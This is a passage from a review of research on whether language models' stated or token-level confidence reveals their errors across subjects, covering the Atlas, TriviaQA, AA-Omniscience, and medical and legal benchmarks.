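Cacioli suggests that an applied question usually depends on one specific fact, and that having or lacking the fact may leave a clear trace inside the model, while a model can get a formal problem wrong through a series of plausible steps. This is a guess, as the Atlas didn't examine the models' internal activity. The prompt may also have contributed. Models that don't reason before replying had to pick an option on a mathematics problem before working through it, so their confidence was in an answer they hadn't checked.

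The way models are asked about their confidence probably affects the results. Twenty of the models had also taken an earlier test by Cacioli, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The correlation between their AUROCs on the two tests was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the earlier test, yet its stated confidence in the Atlas had an AUROC of 0.769, among the better results. The tests differed in both their questions and the form of the confidence signal, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible. Either way, the Atlas ranking applies to stated confidence on MMLU, and Cacioli says the next step is to repeat the test on a different benchmark.

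### Pooling in the Atlas's own figures

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest spread across subjects of any model in the Atlas. Its AUROC is 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. The pooled figure of 0.712 does not show this difference.

The science figure needs some caution because this run stopped after 981 questions and included only seven science errors. Cacioli's interval of 0.470 to 0.497 is much narrower than seven errors can justify, probably because all seven carried the same very high confidence as nearly all the right answers, so resampling them can't produce a low-confidence error. The gap between science and applied questions is probably real, since the interval for applied questions starts at 0.794. But this model is the most extreme of 33, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gap.

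Pooling also changes which of two models looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pooled AUROC is 6 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 is 4 points ahead on the plain mean of the six groups. Cacioli's error counts make it possible to work out why. The middle row of the table averages the six AUROCs again, but weights each group by its number of right–wrong pairs, as a pooled AUROC does.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
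|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the six groups | 0.657 | 0.695 |
| Mean weighted by pairs within each group | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| Pooled AUROC, including pairs across groups | 0.712 | 0.649 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the rise comes from the weights. It made 32 of its 62 errors on applied questions and on social and moral ones, so these two groups, where its confidence was most informative, count the most. For GPT-5.4, the weights hardly matter. The loss comes from pairing right answers in one group with wrong answers in another. These pairs make up 84% of the total and have an average AUROC of only about 0.64. Mismatched confidence levels across subjects would have this effect. GPT-5.4 made 41 of its 157 errors in formal reasoning, and if those had higher confidence than many right answers elsewhere, they would lower the pooled figure.

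The pooled AUROC is above the mean AUROC of the six groups for 19 of the 33 models and below it for 14. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 lose more than 4 points.

### Better doubting or fewer errors

Newer models often have higher pooled AUROCs. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5 and then levelled off. Google's open models improved more, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B.

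A rise like this can happen in two ways. The newer model may be better at assigning low confidence to the errors it still makes, or it may no longer make the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. Both are improvements, but only the first helps a user catch the remaining errors. To tell them apart, Cacioli checked how the newer model handled the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

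| Older and newer model | Questions | Now right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45% | −6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 |

Gemma 4 improved on Gemma 3 mostly by making fewer errors. It corrected more than four-fifths of Gemma 3's confident mistakes, but its confidence on the rest was nearly as high as Gemma 3's. It also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, with an average confidence of 91.

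Opus 4.5 corrected only about a third of its predecessor's confident mistakes, but average confidence on the ones it still got wrong fell from 89 to 81. Opus 4.7 shows a similar pattern. Its confidence averaged 72 on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the 8-point drop in confidence. The test selects errors on which the older model was unusually confident, and almost any second measurement would be less extreme, so some drop is expected. But the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7 selects questions in the same way and finds no drop. Opus 4.5 is less confident in its errors than Opus 4.1, but 81 is still high for a set of answers that are all wrong, and a user who took its numbers at face value would trust most of them.

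These results are pooled, and the gain looks uneven across subjects. Between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.795 in factual recall and from 0.636 to 0.765 in natural science. On applied questions, where Opus 4.1 was already strong, it went from 0.838 to 0.821. Each of these figures is based on only 11 to 18 errors, so the pattern is tentative. But a law firm that upgraded because of the pooled gain would have no evidence that the new model was better at flagging its errors in applied work.

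### Trivia questions and token probabilities

The signal-detection study examines the same problem, but with small models, open-ended questions and a confidence figure that the models do not state. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered 5,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions. They answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, for a total of 224,000 answers. The results by subject come from TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

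To measure how informative the average log-probability of an answer's tokens is, Cacioli uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that it removes:

$$\text{metacognitive information}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator $H$ is the entropy of correctness, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. The numerator $I$ is the mutual information, which is the average reduction in that uncertainty after seeing the confidence. A value of 0 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it always determines whether an answer is right.

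The six answers used earlier to illustrate the other measures show how the scale works. Three of the six are right, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. In the group with 90% confidence, two of three are right, and in the group with 60% confidence, one of three. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.918 bits:

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.918$$

Confidence therefore removes 0.082 bits of uncertainty, and the measure is 0.082. The AUROC for the same six answers was 0.67, so a score that looks low on this scale can still reflect a useful signal.

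For the real data, Cacioli sorts the log-probabilities into eight groups. Small samples show some information by chance, so Cacioli also shuffles the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracts the amount of information that the shuffled data produce. Across all TriviaQA questions, the base version of Llama 3 scored highest, at 0.300, and Gemma 2 scored lowest, at 0.151. If a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rises from 48% to 74% for the Llama model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2.

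The results by subject, after Cacioli corrected the marking in the third version of the paper, are these:

| Subject | Llama 3, tuned | Mistral | Llama 3, base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
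| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Science and technology is the weakest subject for all four models. For the tuned Llama model, the information found in science is barely half that found over the whole test. Science is only just behind geography for Gemma 2, and only just behind sports for the base Llama model. If the models were independent and every subject were equally likely to come last, the chance of all four having the same weakest subject would be 1 in 216. The real chance is higher because the models answered the same questions and two of them share a base model. A batch of odd science questions could have affected all four.

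Natural science was also near the bottom in the Atlas, which used different models, a different signal and a different style of question. The weakness is therefore less likely to come from one prompt or one set of questions. The difference in measures is a minor issue, because metacognitive information and AUROC ranked the four models identically in the trivia study.

But the two studies overlap on little else. TriviaQA has no category for formal reasoning, law or medicine, so its results can't confirm the rest of the Atlas ordering. They also suggest that the Atlas's groups may be too broad. Nearly everything in TriviaQA is factual recall, which is a single group in the Atlas, yet Gemma 2's confidence was more than three times as informative about pop culture as about science. The trivia study covers only small models, so it is unknown whether large current models show the same spread.

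### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues divided the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience into 42 topics within six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose domains that account for a large part of the economy (44% of US wages in 2024) and in which people already use language models. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded any that were too easy or ambiguous. Answers are short and exact, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

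The main score was originally called the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions:

$$\text{Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model at 0 gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The index combines a model's accuracy, $A$, with its hallucination rate, $H$, which measures how often it answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't have the correct answer. With both expressed as fractions, the index equals $100\,[A-H(1-A)]$. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest scores 20. A model that answers 20% correctly and declines the rest also scores 20, though a user who can't check the answers would much prefer it.

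When Jackson and colleagues launched the test on 16 November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Some lower-ranked models also placed much differently in individual domains than they did overall. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

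Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field, which is sound advice for anyone who needs facts. Those results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because a model can lead in a field just by having more knowledge of it. Over the whole test, Grok 4 was slightly more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%) but had a much higher hallucination rate (64% against 48%). Grok 4's lead in health may therefore reflect better medical knowledge rather than a greater tendency to decline questions it can't answer.

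Scores have risen quickly since then. The highest index on the original test, which was replaced in October 2026, was 44, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new version from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

These models reach high scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers are roughly 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and it scores higher despite being about 9 points less accurate. A low hallucination rate isn't enough for a high score either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of Jackson and colleagues' test, 1%, but it probably declined nearly every question.

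The published results lack important information for comparing subjects. Both the original paper and the current results page show domain scores only in normalised form, with the best model in each domain in green and the worst in red. A reader can see which model leads in law, but not whether that model does worse in law than in health. If every model scored below zero in law, the highest-scoring one would still be green. Neither source gives a hallucination rate for any domain, which would show where a model fails to admit ignorance.

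Jackson and colleagues have made 600 of their questions public. Overall scores on the public and private questions correlate closely (0.991 across 86 models). But the public set averages only 100 questions per domain, and the researchers warn that its domain results are unreliable.

### Calibration from subject to subject

None of the three projects reports calibration by subject. Of the studies that do, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful design, because it varied subject and difficulty separately. It tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by specialists who had doctorates or were working towards them. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy and ECE when the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence level.

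| Subject | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% right, ECE 2.9 points | 96%, 4.0 | 69%, 20.1 |
| Physics | 72%, 20.6 | 67%, 25.3 | 43%, 43.4 |
| Chemistry | 79%, 12.5 | 59%, 31.1 | 35%, 48.5 |

At college level, GPT-4o's ECE is 4 points in biology and 31 in chemistry. Combining them into one "natural science" score would hide a difference as large as any between broad fields. But in all three subjects, ECE is high wherever accuracy is low. In the seven cells with accuracy below 80%, accuracy ranged from 35% to 79%. If the model was overconfident throughout those cells, its average confidence in each was accuracy plus ECE, or about 84% to 93%. GPT-4o's confidence therefore barely changed, and most of the difference in calibration came from how hard the questions were.

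Michael and colleagues support this reading with a test in which the subject never changes. Models are told a person's sex and current age, guess the age at which the person will die, and state their confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The same models were therefore heavily overconfident on hard versions of the question and underconfident on easy ones. An evaluator who finds that a model is overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in biology may likewise have found a difference in difficulty.

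The effect was much weaker in models that reason before answering. As questions got harder, overconfidence grew about a quarter as fast in the five reasoning models as in the six others. GPT-4o is one of those six, so the differences between subjects in the table may be larger than they would be for current models.

Confidence is sometimes more sensitive to difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was more confident in the domains where it was more accurate. All their questions used the same template, asking the model to name one thing that meets a condition, so wording can't explain the difference between domains. This sensitivity improves calibration, but it also raises a pooled AUROC without helping anyone who works in a single domain.

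Some studies find little variation between subjects. *I-CALM* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subject areas and up to ten answer options. Calibration was similar in most subjects, and rewording the prompt made little difference, but law and engineering had clearly higher ECE and Brier scores. The subjects ranked in the same order whether confidence was taken from the model's stated confidence or from token probabilities, so the exceptions don't seem to come from how confidence was measured.

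*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) is about a different skill, putting a known risk into words. Most models' performance varied with the subject of the example, but no subject was consistently better or worse. GPT-5.4's performance hardly varied, and its average calibration score on statements of likelihood was 0.96 out of 1. In the Atlas, however, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.539 to 0.818, so its even performance at describing risks evidently doesn't carry over to judging its own answers.

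Other recent work suggests that miscalibration is still common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the best-calibrated model tested on MMLU-Pro, while several others were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images from 30 academic disciplines, all eight models were overconfident. Even Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points, and the largest gap was 60 points. These figures cover whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether overconfidence is spread evenly across subjects.

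Correcting the overall figure doesn't necessarily correct the figures for individual subjects. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusted confidence using all the data together, but answers at 90–100% confidence still showed errors in six MMLU topics, including nutrition, applied ethics and computer security.

### How far the results agree

The three main projects agree that overall results are a poor guide to results in a single subject. Beyond that, the only agreement is on science, where confidence was relatively uninformative in both the Atlas and the trivia study. AA-Omniscience could provide a third test if Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates by domain.

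Otherwise, the projects measure different things. The Atlas tests whether a model's stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. The trivia study tests whether the same is true of the probability the model assigns to an answer in its own words. AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers or declines, which depends on its willingness to guess as well as on any sense of what it knows. Stated confidence and token probabilities are only loosely correlated even within one model, so a model could do well in law on one of these tests and badly on another without the results contradicting each other.

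Law belongs to the Atlas's applied group, which had the best discrimination, but it was one of the two worst-calibrated subjects in *I-CALM*. The two results come from different models and questions, but a single model could show both if its confidence were usually higher on right legal answers than on wrong ones, but far too high on both.

The Atlas's result for applied questions does not show that models are safe to use in law or medicine. Models got about one in six of these questions wrong, their lowest accuracy in any of the six subject groups. An AUROC of 0.75 is also too low to filter out most of those errors without withholding many correct answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed.

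Examinations are also easier to judge than practice. An MMLU question supplies the relevant facts, lists four options and has one agreed answer. In practice, a patient may leave out an important symptom, and the model gets no list of possible diagnoses. Cacioli describes the Atlas as an account of benchmark performance, not a certificate for deployment. The applied group's score also pools law, medicine and accounting, so a model whose warnings fail in one branch of medicine could still score well.

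## What tests inside medicine and law have found

A cardiology department needs to know how well a model judges its own cardiology answers, but a score for "medicine" averages cardiology with dozens of other specialties. A score for "law" averages over courts, jurisdictions and kinds of question. A few studies have tested narrower areas within these fields. The medical studies mostly measure confidence, or whether a model declines to answer when it should, while the legal studies mostly count wrong answers, which is weaker evidence about self-knowledge.

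### Eleven clinical specialties

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compares specialties in the most detail. It tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. The six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, have 145 exam questions each. The five uncommon ones, which include clinical psychology and speech-language pathology, have between 106 and 372 questions each, taken from online mock tests and practice exams. Differences in results between common and uncommon specialties may therefore be due to the different sources of questions.

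Testoni and Calixto compared four confidence signals. Two use the token probabilities of a single answer, either averaged over the tokens or combined into one probability for the whole answer. For the third, the model answers, then rereads the question with its answer and rates its certainty. The fourth, *semantic entropy*, is a form of sample agreement. The model answers each question ten times, and $p_k$ is the share of those answers that choose option $k$:

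$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two options gives 1 bit. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Entropy performed best overall on calibration and discrimination, so the researchers used it to compare specialties.

Semantic entropy's drawback is that it requires generating ten answers. For the two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto also tried a method that takes less computation. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, and fitted a regression to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the regression's AUROC was 0.79, between semantic entropy (0.84) and the better of the two token methods (0.69). For s1.1-32B, it was 0.77, no better than the best token method and well below semantic entropy's 0.86.

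Within specialties, the most accurate model was often not the one with the most useful confidence. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of questions right and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but the Llama model was better calibrated (p = 0.05). In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got only 51% right but had the best AUROC. It also had the best AUROC over the whole test, with some of the worst calibration. A weak model may have an advantage on this measure because its ten answers differ when it guesses, while a strong model's remaining errors may be misconceptions that it repeats. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The small model also lost its lead and fell to third when Testoni and Calixto raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.

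Extra medical training didn't help equally across subjects. OpenBioLLM-70B, a Llama model trained further on biomedical text, did well in biomedical engineering but poorly in cardiology and infectious diseases. It was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, at 72%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

That last result comes from a second way of dividing the test, into questions about diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures, and everything else. Definitions were easiest for most models. On the harder types, the models' confidence was also a less reliable guide to which answers were right. A specialty's score therefore depends partly on its mix of question types.

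### What the specialty figures can support

For the open models, the paper plots calibration and discrimination by specialty without giving the numbers. It does give them for three OpenAI models, again with semantic entropy as the signal:

| Specialty | Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | GPT-4.1 mini AUROC | GPT-4o mini AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
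| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 89% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Infectious diseases | 145 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
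| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Speech-language pathology | 130 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Outside speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1's accuracy ranges only from 88% to 94%, but its AUROC ranges from 0.71 to 0.95. The model is about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but its confidence looks much more informative in cardiology.

Much of this spread could be noise. At 90% accuracy, 145 questions produce about 15 errors, and with so few errors, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error above 0.1. Cardiology leads gastroenterology by 0.15, which is borderline for two specialties picked after seeing the results. The two smaller models show no special strength in cardiology.

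Results that recur across models are more convincing. Clinical psychology has the highest AUROC for all three models, and paediatrics ranks first or second among the six common specialties for each. However, GPT-4.1 made only six or seven errors in clinical psychology, and the three models come from one company and answered the same questions.

The calibration figures for these models are unusable. The paper reports the mean of ECE and the Brier score, and for GPT-4.1 in speech-language pathology that mean is 0.016. The Brier score could then be at most 0.032, which requires very high confidence in nearly every right answer and very low confidence in nearly every wrong one. The AUROC would then be close to 1, but the same table lists it as 0.50. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the error may affect the whole column.

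### Speech-language pathology

The ten open models got between 27% and 35% of the speech-language pathology questions right, and the three OpenAI models got 31%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Testoni and Calixto note that the dataset's makers had found the same thing.

Ability makes a large difference in every subject except speech-language pathology. In gastroenterology, for example, accuracy rises from 46% for Mistral 7B to 85% for s1.1-32B, but in speech-language pathology the same two models score 29% and 32%. Models may know almost nothing about speech-language pathology and be unable to tell, but the large differences in other subjects are a reason to doubt this. A faulty answer key would also produce this pattern. If most of the marked answers were wrong, every model would score near 25% and have an AUROC near 0.5, however well it knew the subject or judged its own answers.

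This is only a suspicion, because the paper doesn't examine the answer key. Exam results from audiology, a neighbouring profession, give it some indirect support. The review *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* cites studies in which ChatGPT-4 scored 75% on Taiwan's qualifying exam for audiologists, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both passed another audiology exam. A speech therapist could settle the matter by checking a few dozen of the 130 questions.

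Some of the speech-language pathology answers marked wrong may be right, so the result shouldn't count as a failure of self-knowledge until someone checks them. The subject supplies 7% of the questions but more than a third of GPT-4.1's errors, so a pooled AUROC would also depend heavily on these disputed answers.

### Prediction sets

Testoni and Calixto also tested *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score. The model answers a question 20 times, and every option whose share of those answers meets a threshold goes into the set. The researchers chose the threshold beforehand using separate questions, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. It was 35% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 20% for OpenBioLLM-70B. Each model had one threshold for all six common specialties, and the method guarantees 90% coverage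 only on average across them.

The table gives the share of questions whose set contained the right answer, known as *coverage*.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 83.4% | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Neurology | 85.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.7% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
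| Paediatrics | 87.6% | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| All six | 85.5% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| Average options per set | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.40 |

The paper counts every coverage figure below 90% as a failure, so OpenBioLLM-70B fails in infectious diseases and passes in cardiology. But with 145 questions per specialty, a model whose true coverage is 90% will often score anywhere from 85% to 95%. Each model's six figures have a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, about what chance would produce if its coverage were the same in every specialty.

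These results therefore show no clear difference between specialties. They do show a general problem with Llama 3.1 70B, because 85.5% over about 870 questions is too far below 90% to be luck. The breakdown by question type is even less reliable. OpenBioLLM-70B's 86.7% on definitions, which also counts as a failure, is only 13 questions out of 15.

### Questions with no right answer

Exam questions always include a right answer among the options, so they don't test whether a model can recognize that something is missing. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that does, called MetaMedQA, in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. They took questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to each.

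Griot's doctoral thesis, *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models*, includes a version of the article and describes how the team made these options correct for some questions. The team altered 125 questions, mostly so that none of the original options was right. For example, one question lists seven patients' breathing rates and asks for the most common value. The answer was 32 until the team changed two of the 32s to 31s, which left no correct answer among the original options.

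They also found 52 questions that were already unanswerable, such as one about a photograph that the dataset doesn't include. Finally, they added 100 questions about the Glianorex, a gland that Griot had invented for an earlier test. The finished test has 1,373 questions. The correct answer is an original option in 1,096 of them, "None of the above" in 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" in 162.

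The Glianorex questions make up most of that last group. In the earlier test, models scored well on these questions about the gland, while physicians did no better than chance, so the questions evidently contain clues that a good test-taker can use. A model that follows those clues may pick the intended answer, but it still fails to recognise that it knows nothing about the gland.

Griot and colleagues tested 12 models available in June 2024. Software forced each model to choose a letter and a confidence from 1 to 5 without reasoning first. Most models gave a confidence of 5 almost every time. GPT-4o did best of the three that varied their confidence. It was right on 83% of the questions where its confidence was 5, and 46% where it was 3 or 4. It recognised 46% of the questions with no right option, but only 4% of the unanswerable ones. Nine of the 12 models recognised none of the unanswerable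 questions.

The least accurate model, Yi 1.5 9B, scored highest at spotting missing answers. It chose "None of the above" for 38% of all questions, so it got many of the questions with missing answers right by chance. Without Yi and another model that overused this option, the score had a correlation of 0.95 with overall accuracy. Rejecting four wrong diagnoses requires knowing that they are wrong, so this part of the test probably measures medical knowledge at least as much as self-knowledge.

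GPT-4o's score on the unanswerable questions rose from 4% to 52% when Griot told it that some questions might be tricks, be incomplete or lack a correct option. GPT-4o could evidently recognise many of these questions, but rarely did so without that warning.

In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* tested two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5, on the same questions. The table compares their results with GPT-4o's. The figures for ordinary questions are calculated from the overall accuracy and the other two columns.

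| Model | Ordinary questions | No right option | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no warning | 86% | 46% | 4% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, warned | 85% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65% | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 68% | 56% | 85% |

GPT-5.5's confidence is also much more reliable than GPT-4.1 nano's, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.58 and an ECE of 6 points against 28. According to the reanalysis, medical self-knowledge consists of several abilities: telling right answers from wrong ones, noticing when the answer is missing, and recognising a question that nobody could answer. Its results show that a strong model can still fail at the last two.

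GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence for this. Anyone who saw only its AUROC and ECE would think it had fairly good self-knowledge, yet it missed 44% of the unanswerable questions. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5 beat GPT-4.1 nano on every measure, which would also be expected if all the measures reflected a single ability.

More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 nano recognised seven times as many unanswerable questions as the unwarned GPT-4o, despite being much less accurate. However, models in the reanalysis also had to report whether they needed more information, which may have given them a hint that the unwarned GPT-4o lacked. The warned GPT-4o is therefore probably a fairer comparison for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads it by 56% to 52%, or about seven questions, which is well within chance. Much of the apparent progress on unanswerable questions since 2024 may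 therefore come from the prompt. The warning also barely hurt GPT-4o's performance on ordinary questions, so a hospital that uses a model without one is missing an easy improvement.

### Three kinds of medical question and three ways to decline

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested how models respond to different wordings of an option that lets them avoid choosing a wrong answer. They removed the right answer from questions in three medical collections and replaced it with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Two collections contain exam questions, from India and the United States. The third contains real cases from the journal JAMA, each followed by a question about what to do next. The researchers tested 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2.

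Each question on the JAMA cases offered three wrong options and one that let the model avoid choosing any of them. GPT-5.2 chose this last option about half the time when it read "None of the above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Picking at random would have given 25%. In the remaining cases, the model chose a wrong course of action.

Part of the drop may come from reading the options literally, since "I don't know" is an odd answer for a model that has ruled out all three treatments. That would not justify choosing one of those treatments, though. When Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in every collection.

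Error rates also varied by type of medical question. When both "I don't know" and "None of the above" were available, the 17 models on average chose a wrong option for 52% of the US exam questions, 63% of the Indian ones and 71% of the JAMA cases. They also answered "I don't know" least often on the JAMA cases, at 5%, although a cautious doctor would be most likely to admit doubt on real cases. Reasoning before answering also helped least on the JAMA cases, where it raised the use of "None of the above" by only 2.4 points, compared with 8.5 points on the Indian questions.

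These tests show that models often fail to decline when they should. Guo and colleagues recorded only the chosen option, so the results don't show whether the models were less confident in those cases. A model could choose a wrong treatment at 40% confidence, which would give some warning to a user who saw that number.

### Changing a judgement in the light of new facts

Doctors also have to decide how far a new finding should change their view. Medical schools test this with *script concordance*. A student reads a case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, learns one more fact, and rates how much that fact strengthens or weakens the proposal. The score depends on how closely the student's ratings match those of a panel of experts.

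PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 NEJM AI study of this kind by McCoy and colleagues. The researchers gave 750 such questions to ten models and compared their results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. Among the models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Models matched or beat students on several of the exams, but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

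The models typically overreacted to new facts. They chose the ends of the scale too often and changed their answers when the new fact should have made no difference. Models trained to reason were especially prone to this. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, although o1-preview usually scores higher on medical tests.

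McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it is different from average confidence exceeding accuracy, because the models rated the diagnosis or treatment, not the chance that their own answers were right. A model could exaggerate the importance of a blood test in some answers and still give low confidence to exactly those answers.

Reasoning models do well at some kinds of clinical judgement. The medical reference service epocrates reports that o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks in a study in *Science*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 published cases.

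Results also differ between the stages of a single case. HealthDay (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but much weaker at listing possible diagnoses at the start. The study combines five skills in one score, which ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4, according to the hospital group Mass General Brigham. These results measure accuracy rather than self-knowledge, but they show that an average over one specialty can hide a weak stage. Doctors also have the least information for catching an error at the start of a case.

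### Law: wrong answers by jurisdiction

The early evidence on law comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which asked four models about a random sample of US cases from each level of the federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to how it related to another case as precedent. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. All four models, which also included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now old, so these rates are of historical interest only.

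The pattern behind them is more relevant to other models. All four models did better on newer cases, better-known cases and cases from more prominent jurisdictions. A single rate for "US case law" therefore understated their reliability for a lawyer asking about a famous recent judgment and overstated it for one asking about an obscure case. Lawyers are also more likely to need help with obscure cases, because those are harder to check from memory.

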